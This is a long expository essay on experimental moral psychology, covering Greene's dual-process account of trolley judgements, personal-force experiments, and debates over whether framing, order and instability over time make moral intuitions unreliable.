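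In the 2010 notes, Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings, such as those for portraits or landscapes, are quick and need no expertise, but they work only in situations the manufacturer anticipated. Manual mode is slow but can handle almost anything. Greene's example of an automatic moral response is the immediate sense that it is wrong for children to set fire to a dog. We need manual mode when a vegetarian friend argues that eating factory-farmed pigs is just as bad, and we debate whether the cases really differ. Unlike a photographer, who can turn the automatic settings off, people can only override their automatic moral responses.

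The 2001 scans compared different sets of dilemmas, so they could not show that the processes compete. In *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) scanned 32 more people and added the data from the nine people in the second 2001 experiment. They paid special attention to difficult personal dilemmas, which were those that participants took a long time to answer.

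In one of these, the crying baby dilemma, you are hiding with other villagers from enemy soldiers when your baby starts to cry. If you don't smother the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby. Participants disagreed about this case and took a long time to answer, but they quickly and unanimously condemned a teenager who was considering killing her unwanted newborn. Both cases should provoke an aversion to killing a baby, but the consequences strongly favour doing so only in the first. The theory therefore predicts more conflict and more controlled reasoning in cases like the first.

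The scans matched both predictions. Difficult personal dilemmas produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with conflict between responses. They also produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal lobes, which researchers associate with reasoning and control. Within the difficult dilemmas, frontal and parietal regions were more active when people gave utilitarian answers than when they gave deontological ones. The posterior cingulate, which the team had linked with emotion in 2001, was also more active during utilitarian answers, a result that fits the team's account less well. Greene replies that this was one of 43 findings in the paper, many of them hard to interpret, and that the region takes part in many kinds of task.

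Brain activity that accompanies an answer may not have caused it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes a 2008 experiment in which Greene, Morelli and colleagues tried to interfere with controlled reasoning directly. Participants read difficult personal dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time, while a stream of digits ran beneath the text. In the "cognitive load" condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning, this second task should make those answers slower, less common or both.

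The cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. This time the team left out the dilemmas that had distorted the earlier response times. The pattern held when the team analyzed the results by participant and, more weakly, by dilemma. But the load did not make utilitarian answers less common, which Greene says would have been a stronger result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people use controlled reasoning when they give utilitarian answers to hard cases, but it does not show that they would answer differently if they reasoned less. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes the effect of load as still debated, and Greene gives more weight to studies of patients whose brain damage has dulled their emotions.

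### Personal force

The three conditions from 2001 were only a first attempt to describe what triggers the emotional response. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, points out that dual-process theory does not depend on those conditions. There could be two competing processes even if they described the trigger badly.

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues proposed a more exact trigger, which they called personal force. An agent uses personal force when the force on the victim comes directly from the agent's muscles, as when one person pushes another by hand or with a pole. Firing a gun or opening a trap door also takes muscle, but the force on the victim comes from an explosion or gravity.

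The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them $3 each. Each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case, in which a man named Joe can save five people by making a workman with a heavy backpack fall onto the track. The approval figures come from Greene's notes.

| How Joe makes the workman fall | Personal force | Participants | Found it acceptable |
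|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trap door with a switch next to him | No | 160 | 59% |
| Opens a trap door with a distant switch | No | 82 | 63% |

Approval was almost twice as high when Joe used a switch. Neither touching the workman nor standing close to him made a significant difference. The team concluded that the effect of physical contact that Cushman, Young and Hauser had reported in 2006 was really an effect of personal force. They found the same pattern among 91 online participants who read about an overloaded speedboat. On the 2006 study's seven-point scale, pushing a passenger overboard scored 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, while accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3.

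To test whether people disapprove of pushing because they doubt that it would work, the researchers followed the footbridge question by asking participants how likely Joe's action was to turn out as described, better or worse. Those who expected a worse outcome rated the action lower, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. According to Greene, the same adjustment reduced the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

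In all four footbridge versions, the workman's fall is the means of stopping the trolley. To see whether personal force matters when harm is a side effect, the team gave 366 people one of four other cases:

- In the loop case, Joe diverts the trolley onto a looped track, where a man's body stops it.
- In a variant of the loop case, a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect.
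- In a collision case, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch, and knocks a man off as he runs.
- In a pushing case, Joe has to push the man out of the way to reach the switch.

Participants rated the deliberate push significantly lower than each of the other actions, and the other three did not differ significantly from one another. The team also reanalysed 19 cases from the 2006 study by Cushman and colleagues, using the same seven-point scale. Greene and colleagues report these average ratings:

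| | Harm is a means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the ratings by 0.66 when the harm was a means but had no significant effect when it was a side effect. These results suggest that people object especially strongly to the deliberate use of muscular force against someone. Intention may matter even without force, since in those cases harm as a means was still rated 0.67 lower on average than harm as a side effect.

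### The evolutionary argument

To get from these findings to a conclusion about ethics, Greene and Singer need moral premises as well. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argues from the origin of the aversion to pushing. Violence at close quarters is far older than trolleys and switches, and older than the human capacity for abstract reasoning. Greene suggests that a strong, automatic aversion to it would have helped ancestors who could hurt one another but needed to cooperate to survive. Singer's argument can be set out like this:

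1. Empirical: People judge pushing more harshly than diverting because the thought of pushing triggers an emotional aversion.
2. Empirical: This aversion evolved among ancestors who could harm each other only at close quarters.
3. Moral: Killing someone by a method that was available to those ancestors is no worse than killing them by a newer method.
4. Conclusion: The aversion gives no reason to think that pushing is worse than diverting.

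The argument also discredits the utilitarian answer unless the judgement that five deaths are worse than one has a different kind of origin. Singer thinks it does, which is a further empirical claim.

### Deontological theory as rationalisation

Greene's 2008 argument covers much more than trolley problems. In 1972, Singer asked why people feel obliged to save a child drowning in front of them, even if it ruins their clothes, but feel free to buy luxuries when the money could save children abroad. Greene answers that the nearby child triggers an emotional response that distant children do not.

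He cites an experiment by Small and Loewenstein in which participants could share $10 with someone who had lost their own $10. Some participants drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others knew they would draw it afterwards. The first group gave 60% more on average, although neither group knew anything else about the recipient.

Greene sees the same pattern in judgements about punishment. Baron and Ritov asked people about fining a vaccine company after a child died from its vaccine. Most thought the fine should be the same whether it would lead the company to make a safer vaccine or to stop making a useful one. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked people to rate how outrageous various corporate wrongs were and how severely to punish them, and the average outrage and punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.98. People seem to punish in proportion to their anger,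 and many deontologists defend something similar in saying that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it does any good.

Greene imagines a friend, Alice, who explains her opinions of the people she dates by their wit, kindness or self-absorption. You then notice that she has liked everyone taller than six foot four and nobody shorter. You could reasonably suspect that her explanations are rationalisations without examining any of them. Greene makes a similar case against deontological theories:

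1. Empirical: Emotional responses predict deontological judgements about sacrifice, aid and punishment.
2. Empirical: People readily invent reasons for choices when they don't know what caused them.
3. Empirical: These emotions evolved because they helped our ancestors to spread their genes.
4. Moral: The circumstances that shaped the emotions, such as whether our ancestors could meet a victim face to face, have no bearing on what is right.
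5. Conclusion: Deontological theories are probably rationalisations of these emotions, so their agreement with people's intuitions is poor evidence that they are true.

Greene supports the second premise with an experiment in which shoppers chose between identical pairs of tights. They tended to prefer the pairs on the right, but said they had chosen for the knit or the sheerness.

Greene presents the conclusion, which does not follow deductively from the premises, as the best explanation of a coincidence. Philosophers who claim to derive rights and duties from reason keep reaching the conclusions that people's emotions already favour. A deontologist could reply that the emotions track moral truths, but would then have to explain how evolution produced emotions that do so. Greene thinks Kant could assume that God had matched human feelings to the moral law, while modern philosophers need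 another account. He does not claim that every evolutionary by-product is a mistake. For example, he sees nothing wrong with parents loving their adopted children, even though this does not spread the parents' own genes.

### Judgements that respond to irrelevant features

The 2009 experiments allow a narrower argument, which does not depend on any account of evolution. In the notes, Greene introduces it with research on juries. Evidence that a defendant's race affects verdicts does not by itself show that the verdicts are unfair. It does so together with the moral premise that race should not affect them. Greene argues in the same way about trolley cases:

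1. Empirical: The presence of personal force strongly affects people's judgements about trolley cases.
2. Moral: Personal force makes no difference to whether such an act is acceptable.
3. First conclusion: People's judgements about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.
4. Empirical: Utilitarian reasoning about these cases considers only the number of lives, which is the same whether Joe uses a pole or a trap door.
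5. Second conclusion: The error comes from the automatic responses behind deontological answers.

Greene thinks almost everyone, including deontologists, would accept the second premise. Berker objects that the argument depends on this moral premise and that the neuroscience contributes nothing. Greene replies that the first premise is an experimental finding. He adds that brain scans help to support dual-process theory, which underlies the fourth premise, though other evidence could support the theory too.

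Deontologists might point out that people also respond to the distinction between means and side effects, which many philosophers consider morally important. Greene answers that this distinction cannot explain why people object more to the pole than to the trap door, since the workman's fall is a means in both cases.

He also argues that unreliable intuitions are a bigger problem for deontologists than for utilitarians. The most persuasive objections to utilitarianism are cases where its verdict seems terrible, such as the footbridge case, and they weaken if the intuitions are doubtful. Deontologists can reject particular intuitions, but they cannot dismiss intuitions in general without losing most of the evidence for their principles.

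### Automatic responses to unfamiliar problems

Greene admits that the argument from irrelevant features leaves deontologists a way out. Deontology might be largely correct, and people's intuitions might simply apply it imperfectly. He therefore offers a more general argument, based on the comparison with a camera:

1. Empirical: Automatic responses are likely to handle a problem well only if trial and error has shaped them, through personal experience, learning from others or natural selection.
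2. Empirical: Some moral problems are too new for this to have happened.
3. Empirical: Deontological judgements come mainly from automatic responses, and utilitarian judgements come mainly from controlled reasoning.
4. Normative: People should not rely on a mental process for a task at which it is likely to fail.
5. Conclusion: When people face new moral problems, they should rely less on deontological intuitions and more on controlled reasoning.

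The fourth premise is a rule about how to think, and it does not assume that utilitarianism is true. Greene holds that automatic responses are a poor guide to new problems, whatever standard one uses to judge the solutions. His examples of new problems are global warming, which nobody has had the chance to solve by trial and error, and the opportunity to save a distant stranger's life at little cost. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) concludes that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Consequentialist theories, which include utilitarianism, judge acts ultimately by their consequences.

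He does not want people to calculate the consequences of everything they do. In the notes he says that automatic responses give the right answer most of the time, and that it is good that people don't normally have to think about whether to keep promises, look after their children or push someone off a footbridge. He worries mainly that people trust the same responses when they decide how much they owe the distant poor. He suggests that poverty might quickly disappear if everyone thought about it as consequentialists do.

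## The case that changeable answers make moral intuitions untrustworthy

Greene and Singer ask people to distrust deontological intuitions and keep judging by the number of lives saved. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that nobody should trust any moral intuition without independent support for it. His reason is that people's answers to moral questions can change with the wording of the cases and the order in which they read them, and neither has any bearing on right and wrong.

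### From incompatible answers to a need for support

The argument is aimed at moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs even if they can't infer them from anything else. An intuitionist would say that anyone who understands what it is to torture a child for fun can reasonably believe that it is wrong, and doesn't need an argument. Some intuitionists, such as Huemer, ask only that the belief seem true and that nothing count against it, while others require a reliable process or careful reflection. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against all these views, roughly as follows:

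1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects, such as those of order and wording, influence them.
3. Framing effects influence people's intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

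In this argument, an intuition is unreliable if it is too likely to be false. Suppose someone reads that a bystander can kill one person by turning a trolley, and judges that turning it is wrong. If the text had instead described the same act as saving five people, they would have judged it right. One of those judgements must be false. This conclusion depends only on the assumption that wording makes no moral difference, which intuitionists accept too, so philosophers can reach it without an agreed list of moral truths to check intuitions against.

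No way of forming beliefs is perfect, so the argument also depends on how often people go wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong gives no exact limit, but says that a belief isn't justified if the believer should put the chance of error as high as 45%. The limit may be lower when a mistake would have serious consequences. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that moral disagreements can turn friends into enemies.

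They add that inference could still justify moral beliefs. But an inference to a moral conclusion normally needs a moral premise, and if that premise is another intuition, it needs support too. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain where that support could come from, or risk a much more general scepticism about ethics.

### Machery's argument about unusual cases

Edouard Machery makes a related argument about invented cases throughout philosophy, including cases about knowledge and causation. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he reviews experiments on how people judge such cases and finds that, in all but very few, the answers vary between demographic groups or with how the case is presented. He concludes that judgements about most of the tested cases are unreliable. Since he thinks the tested cases are typical, he infers that judgements about most other philosophical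 cases are probably unreliable too. He argues that philosophers should therefore suspend judgement about a case unless they know it is an exception.

Machery thinks people are pretty good at telling right from wrong in everyday life. He blames their unreliable judgments about philosophers' cases on certain "disturbing" features of those cases. The cases are unusual, they split up properties that normally go together, and their incidental details are hard to separate from the point at issue. The footbridge case seems to have all three features. Almost nobody has faced anything like it. Attacking a stranger normally involves malice and makes things worse, but here it is done with good intentions and saves lives. A reader also has to set aside vivid details about the man's size and the fall.

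Herman Cappelen objects in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* that unusual cases can be easy to judge. There are no orange elephants, for instance, but people could easily recognise one. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* challenges the generalisation from the tested cases to other cases, arguing that Gettier cases, a famous family of cases about knowledge, need not have the disturbing features. The review of Machery's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the possibility that his argument rules out some of its own premises.

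*The Reliability of Case Judgments* suggests that instability may instead persist because some cases have no right answer. If there were no fact about whether pushing the stranger is permissible, people who changed their minds would not be making a mistake. But such a case would be of little use for choosing between ethical theories, so this explanation would not help philosophers who rely on it for that purpose.

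### How much error the disease problem reveals

The most famous framing effect comes from a 1981 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked participants to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

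| | Wording about people saved | Wording about deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the sure programme | 72% | 22% |
| Favoured the gamble | 28% | 78% |

Each participant saw only one wording, but the results still put limits on how many would have changed their choice. Let *a* be the share of people who would choose the sure programme only when they read about lives saved, *b* the share who would choose it only when they read about deaths, and *c* the share who would choose it either way. If the two groups were alike apart from the wording, then:

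*a* + *c* = 72%

*b* + *c* = 22%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a* − *b* = 50%. The share of participants who would have chosen differently under the other wording is *a* + *b*, which equals 50% + 2*b*, so it is at least half. Since *b* can't be more than 22%, that share could be as high as 94%.

The error rate depends on which programme is right. If the sure programme is right, 28% of the first group and 78% of the second chose wrongly, an average of 53%. If the gamble is right, 72% of the first group and 22% of the second chose wrongly, an average of 47%. Both averages are above Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%.

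But the wording causes only part of this error. If 47% of people had chosen the sure programme under both wordings, there would have been no framing effect, but the average error would still have been 53% or 47%, depending on which programme is right. People who change with the wording are right under one wording and wrong under the other, so if half of the participants would change, they contribute 25 percentage points of error. The other 28 or 22 points come from people who would choose the wrong programme under both wordings. A framing effect alone shows only that the average error is at least half the share of people who would change.

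All of this assumes that exactly one programme is right, which is doubtful. Both have an expected death toll of 400, since a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths averages out to 400. A person might reasonably prefer either certainty or a chance of saving everyone, and if both choices are permissible, switching between them is not wrong. The wording has changed what the person wants without giving them a false moral belief. But if they had said that one programme was morally better, and the two were in fact equally good, they would have been mistaken whichever one they named.

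In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked, "Which of the two programs would you favor?" This is a question about preference rather than moral acceptability, and someone can favour one option while thinking the other equally acceptable. The problem is therefore striking evidence that wording affects choices about life and death, but weak evidence that wording produces moral mistakes.

### Order and wording in moral cases

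Petrinovich and O'Neill brought framing effects into the study of trolley cases in 1996. They found that people were more willing to turn the trolley when the text described the act as saving the five rather than killing the one, although participants in both conditions knew that five would live and one would die. They also found that the order of the cases affected some answers, including those to the switch case, but only when the earlier cases were similar.

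Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello later compared people who read the switch case first with people who read the footbridge case first. Liao and colleagues put one or other of those cases before the loop case. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel presented five trolley cases in order from the most acceptable to the least, or the reverse. Demaree-Cotton gives these results:

| Study | Judgement | More acceptable case first | Less acceptable case first |
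|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues | Turning the trolley is acceptable (switch case) | 94% | 78% |
| Lanteri and colleagues | Pushing the man is acceptable | 46% | 48% |
| Liao and colleagues | Turning the trolley is not permissible (loop case) | 34% | 56% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | He should not turn the trolley (switch case) | 32% | 68% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues | He should not push the man | 76% | 80% |

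In the last two studies, the order changed which answer the majority gave about turning the trolley. Wiegmann and colleagues had only 25 people in each group, so their figures are imprecise, but the same pattern appears in all three studies. People are less willing to turn the trolley if they have just thought about pushing someone, but thinking about the trolley first has little effect on how opposed they are to pushing.

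Intuitionists could say that people who read the footbridge case first have learned something from it. Reflective equilibrium requires people to compare cases, and someone who has read the footbridge case may realise that turning the trolley also means killing a person. This could justify the answer they then give to the switch case, but it implies that people who read the switch case on its own, as many survey participants do, answer before they have noticed something important.

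Order also affects judgements about more ordinary wrongs. Haidt and Baron described a man who lies about a defect to sell his car to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, depending on the version. When the versions ran from stranger to friend, 88% of participants rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the order was reversed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects among professional philosophers too, so training in philosophy does not always prevent them.

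McDonald and colleagues estimated the effect of wording by combining 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of some options, usually in terms of lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. In experiments that showed each person only one wording, the average effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.50, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation. For a question that divides people about evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% agreement.

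Journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and this seemed to have skewed the published studies. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing results and added 93 hypothetical ones, which reduced the average effect to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. The corrected figure depends on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen, but the uncorrected one is probably too high.

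Most of this evidence also comes from the disease problem. Of 243 effects, 116 came from the original problem and another 91 from versions that changed details such as the catastrophe or the number of lives. McDonald and colleagues meant to exclude studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, but they included the disease problem, possibly because they counted medical decisions on other people's behalf as moral judgements. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.53 for the altered versions, but 0.46 for everything other than the original. The remaining 36 effects must therefore have been weaker on average, perhaps around 0.3 on a rough calculation that ignores the studies' different weights. The meta-analysis is good evidence that describing a rescue in terms of deaths makes people more willing to gamble, but it provides much less evidence about how far wording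 affects judgements of lying, unfairness or cruelty.

### Disgust and other influences from the surroundings

Psychologists have also looked for influences unrelated to the text. Some experiments tested whether disgust would make moral judgements harsher by having participants make them near a bad smell or after tasting something unpleasant. If it did, the error would be especially embarrassing, because a bad smell in the room is irrelevant to the act participants are judging.

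Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*. They found an average effect of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after they corrected for publication bias. They consider even 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have produced the effect. *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) still describes conflicting findings on broader questions about disgust, such as whether people who are easily disgusted make different moral judgements. Even so, experiments that use bad smells to provoke disgust are weak evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable.

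### The same people a week later

People might change their answers even when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people from Britain and the United States to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, and asked them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the stories harder to recognise. Participants rated whether the character in each case should make the sacrifice, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not).

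The answers on the two occasions had an average correlation of 0.66, below the 0.70 that psychologists often treat as adequate for a test. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of answers perfectly predicted the other. A correlation doesn't show how many people changed sides, so the researchers also counted reversals, in which a person's rating crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Case | Correlation | Reversed |
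|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 20% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 16% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 16% |
| Smother a crying baby to save a hidden group | 0.74 | 12% |
| Push a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% |
| Kill a patient to give five others organs | 0.61 | 8% |

On average, people reversed 14% of their answers. The average reversal covered 3.56 of a possible six points, so these were rarely small adjustments by people close to the middle. If a later answer contradicts an earlier one, at least one of them must be wrong, so a 14% reversal rate implies that, on average, at least 7% of answers are wrong.

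Changed answers would not be worrying if people had thought of better arguments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this possibility by asking the participants back a third time, and 241 of them gave usable answers. Changes made for good reasons should mostly last, but the odds of a reversal between the second and third occasions were about five times higher for answers that had already reversed once. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about the cases or discussing them, and those people accounted for about 19% of the first round of reversals.

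The researchers also considered whether a few fickle people accounted for the reversals. In the first two rounds, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed on one case, 16% on two and about 5% on more. If every participant had the same 14% chance of reversing on each case, the expected figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. The close match suggests that most people are a little unstable and that few are unstable about everything.

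Some reversals may result from the rating task, or from participants not taking an online survey very seriously. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that measurement error could explain much of the instability, in which case people's judgements about real events might be steadier. Only genuine changes of judgement bear on whether people should trust their intuitions, but reversals of either kind are a problem for researchers who use a single dilemma to classify someone as a utilitarian, because about one person in seven would get a different classification the following week.

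### What it means if 80% of judgements are unaffected

Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing effects exist but denies that they are large enough to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. She rewrites his second and third premises to say that framing is *sufficiently likely to determine* people's moral intuitions, then estimates how likely it is. In Lanteri and colleagues' study, 94% of participants accepted turning the trolley when the scenarios came in one order and 78% when they came in the other. She takes this difference to mean that a random participant had a 16% chance of answering differently in the other order, and so an 84% chance of giving the same answer.

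She did the same for other studies that asked for moral judgements, leaving out those that asked only what people preferred or would do. Among the results that showed a framing effect, the average share of unaffected judgements was 80%, which is far from a 45% chance of error. She thinks this is probably enough to give an intuition some initial justification, which further evidence could still overturn.

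McDonald and colleagues reply that Demaree-Cotton missed many studies and misinterpreted the numbers. The difference between two groups is not the chance that a random person's judgement depends on the wording. Demaree-Cotton's calculation for the disease problem assumes that everyone who changes their answer does so in the same direction, but some people may move the other way and cancel out part of the effect. Finding no difference between groups therefore does not show that no individual was affected. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, between 16% and 28% of participants might have answered the switch case differently in the other order. For the footbridge case, where 46% accepted pushing in one order and 48% in the other, the possible range is 2% to 94%.

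Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers therefore need to show the same people both versions. They did this for four types of framing effect, and report that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. But participants who notice that they have seen a question before may try to be consistent, which would hide an effect. And if about 14% of answers reverse within a week with no change in wording, researchers have to subtract that instability before attributing the rest to the frame.

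The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest. Demaree-Cotton's average difference of about 20 percentage points is roughly equivalent to McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected *d* of 0.50 when opinion is evenly divided. If at least 20% of people would change their answer, and they are right under one frame and wrong under the other, framing guarantees an average error of at least 10%, which is well below 45%.

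But the true error could be much higher, because framing experiments reveal only the errors that show up as inconsistency. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, warns against treating consistency as reliability. If 80% of judgements would be the same under another frame, it doesn't follow that 80% are correct, since people can be consistently wrong.

Real situations may also combine several irrelevant influences. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgement, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry but knew of no experiments that had tested whether such influences add up, overlap or cancel out.

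The philosopher Joshua May has also argued that framing effects are too small and infrequent to undermine moral beliefs. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if the estimates were right. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, pose a dilemma for any sweeping argument that moral beliefs are unjustified. Either the suspect influence is not a main basis for people's moral beliefs, or it is a main basis but doesn't make them unjustified. Order and wording seem not to be a main basis. They can tip a judgement, but most people who object to pushing would object in either order.

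Andow thinks this still leaves a problem, because philosophers use the strength of their intuitions as well as their direction. Suppose John and Jane both feel that people shouldn't claim benefits they have no legal right to, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels the first much more strongly and Jane the second, they will probably design different benefits systems. An irrelevant influence that changed the strength of those feelings could therefore change the theory a philosopher ends up with, even if it never changed their direction. Andow suggests that philosophers could rely only on the direction of their intuitions, but doubts that they could easily avoid being swayed by the strength.

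### Whether the descriptions are really equivalent

People can reasonably judge two descriptions differently if the descriptions give them different information. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) argue that many framing effects come from sensible reasoning about what a speaker means. In the disease problem, a participant might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On those readings, the sure programme is better than the gamble under the first wording and worse under the second, so it is reasonable to switch.

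Demaree-Cotton raises a similar objection to experiments that change who is acting. Nadelhoffer and Feltz found that 90% of participants thought it permissible for a man named John to turn the trolley, but only 65% thought it permissible when the text said "you" instead of "John". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton replies that participants know far more about their own motives, abilities and likely distress than about John's, and that some of this could be morally relevant.

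McDonald and colleagues answer that critics would have to make this case separately for each experiment, and that effects of truly equivalent descriptions would still show unreliability. This seems right, and order effects are harder to explain away because moving a case from first to second place doesn't change its wording. But their answer also weakens the meta-analysis as evidence of error, because so many of its results come from the disease problem and its variants, where the alternative reading is plausible.

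### Whether clear cases are steadier

Most of these experiments use dilemmas, which philosophers and psychologists design to be difficult. Demaree-Cotton points to research outside ethics in which framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong opinions or a personal stake. The intuitionist philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context would shake the belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. If so, the fact that people waver about trolley dilemmas would not show that they should doubt all their moral intuitions, just as mistakes about distant objects don't show that people should doubt what they see at arm's length.

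The trolley studies offer some support for this. The order of the cases changed answers to the switch case but had no detectable effect on average answers to the footbridge case, and the transplant case had the fewest reversals a week later. Andow also cites studies by Jennifer Wright in which people's confidence about a case predicted well whether yes-or-no answers to it were stable. But he notes that this could be because a weak intuition needs only a small shift to change from yes to no, while a strong one might shift just as far without changing the answer.

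Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected sacrificial dilemmas to produce less stable answers than other moral questions, but found similar stability when he compared them with two questionnaires about general moral matters, such as fairness and loyalty. This doesn't show whether answers about the clearest cases are more stable, because many questionnaire items are also open to reasonable disagreement, and nobody in these studies judged the torture of a child.

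Sinnott-Armstrong could grant that some intuitions are immune to framing and still argue against intuitionism. A person needs a reason to think that a particular intuition is immune, and relying on that reason looks like the inferential support that intuitionists said was unnecessary. Demaree-Cotton thinks this confuses the belief that turning the trolley is wrong with the belief that the intuition about the trolley is trustworthy. Evidence about framing may be needed to justify the second belief, but nobody could infer from it that turning the trolley is wrong. It only removes a reason for doubt, much as an eye test can reassure someone about their sight without being their reason for believing that there is a tree outside.

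## The case that survey answers are not the intuitions ethics relies on

Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton disagree about how much framing distorts moral intuitions, but both look for the distortion in participants' answers to questions about cases. Some defenders of traditional moral philosophy think this is the wrong place to look. When philosophers appeal to the intuition that pushing the stranger is wrong, they mean what someone judges, or what seems true to them, once they have properly understood the case. A participant's answer may express that, or it may reflect a guess, a misreading or a wish to help the researcher.

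Philosophers can use this objection to defend intuitions against sceptics who point to changeable survey answers. But if those answers are poor evidence that intuitions vary, they are also poor evidence that people share them, so a philosopher who makes the objection can't then cite surveys in support of the principle of double effect.

### Kauppinen's three conditions

In *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, Kauppinen (2007) aims the objection at experimental philosophy, a movement that began early this century and applies social science methods to philosophical questions. He focuses mainly on intuitions about concepts. Some philosophers say, for example, that nobody sincerely judges an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Shaun Nichols tested this by telling students about John, a psychopath who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting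 others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students said John really understood that hurting others is morally wrong, which seems to show that the ordinary concept of moral judgement doesn't require motivation.

Kauppinen replies that when philosophers write "we would say" something about a case, they are not predicting what most students will tick. They are making a claim about how people would answer under three conditions:

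1. They are competent users of the concept.
2. They consider the case in conditions that help them avoid mistakes, with enough information and time, and without strong passions.
3. Only the meaning of the words influences their answer.

He calls judgements that meet these conditions robust intuitions, and calls the rest surface intuitions.

The third condition excludes what linguists call pragmatic influences, which concern what a remark suggests rather than what it literally means. "I had lunch voluntarily" is usually true, but it sounds odd because it suggests that someone usually forces the speaker to eat. Pragmatics might also explain a famous result of Joshua Knobe's. When a company chairman started a profitable programme without caring that it would harm the environment, 82% of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment and he cared just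 as little, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. Participants may have called the harm intentional because saying otherwise would have suggested that the chairman was not to blame.

Kauppinen doubts that a survey could check whether participants meet his conditions. To pick out the competent ones, a researcher needs to know what counts as correct use of the concept, and a majority vote can't settle that. Some people forget to carry when they add large numbers, but they still mean addition and would admit the mistake if someone pointed it out. A whole community could make mistakes of this kind. Researchers do use control questions, for instance to exclude people who think knowing something just means feeling certain of it. Kauppinen approves, but says these researchers have already decided what knowledge is without learning it from a survey.

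To check whether participants had thought carefully, a researcher would have to talk with them. The researcher would ask what they took the story to say, why they answered as they did and whether the answer fits their other judgements. Someone who says that John understands that hurting people is wrong might be asked whether a friend who agrees that eating meat is wrong, but has no inclination to stop, has really become convinced. Kauppinen thinks philosophers have had this kind of conversation since Socrates, and that they can also have it with themselves.

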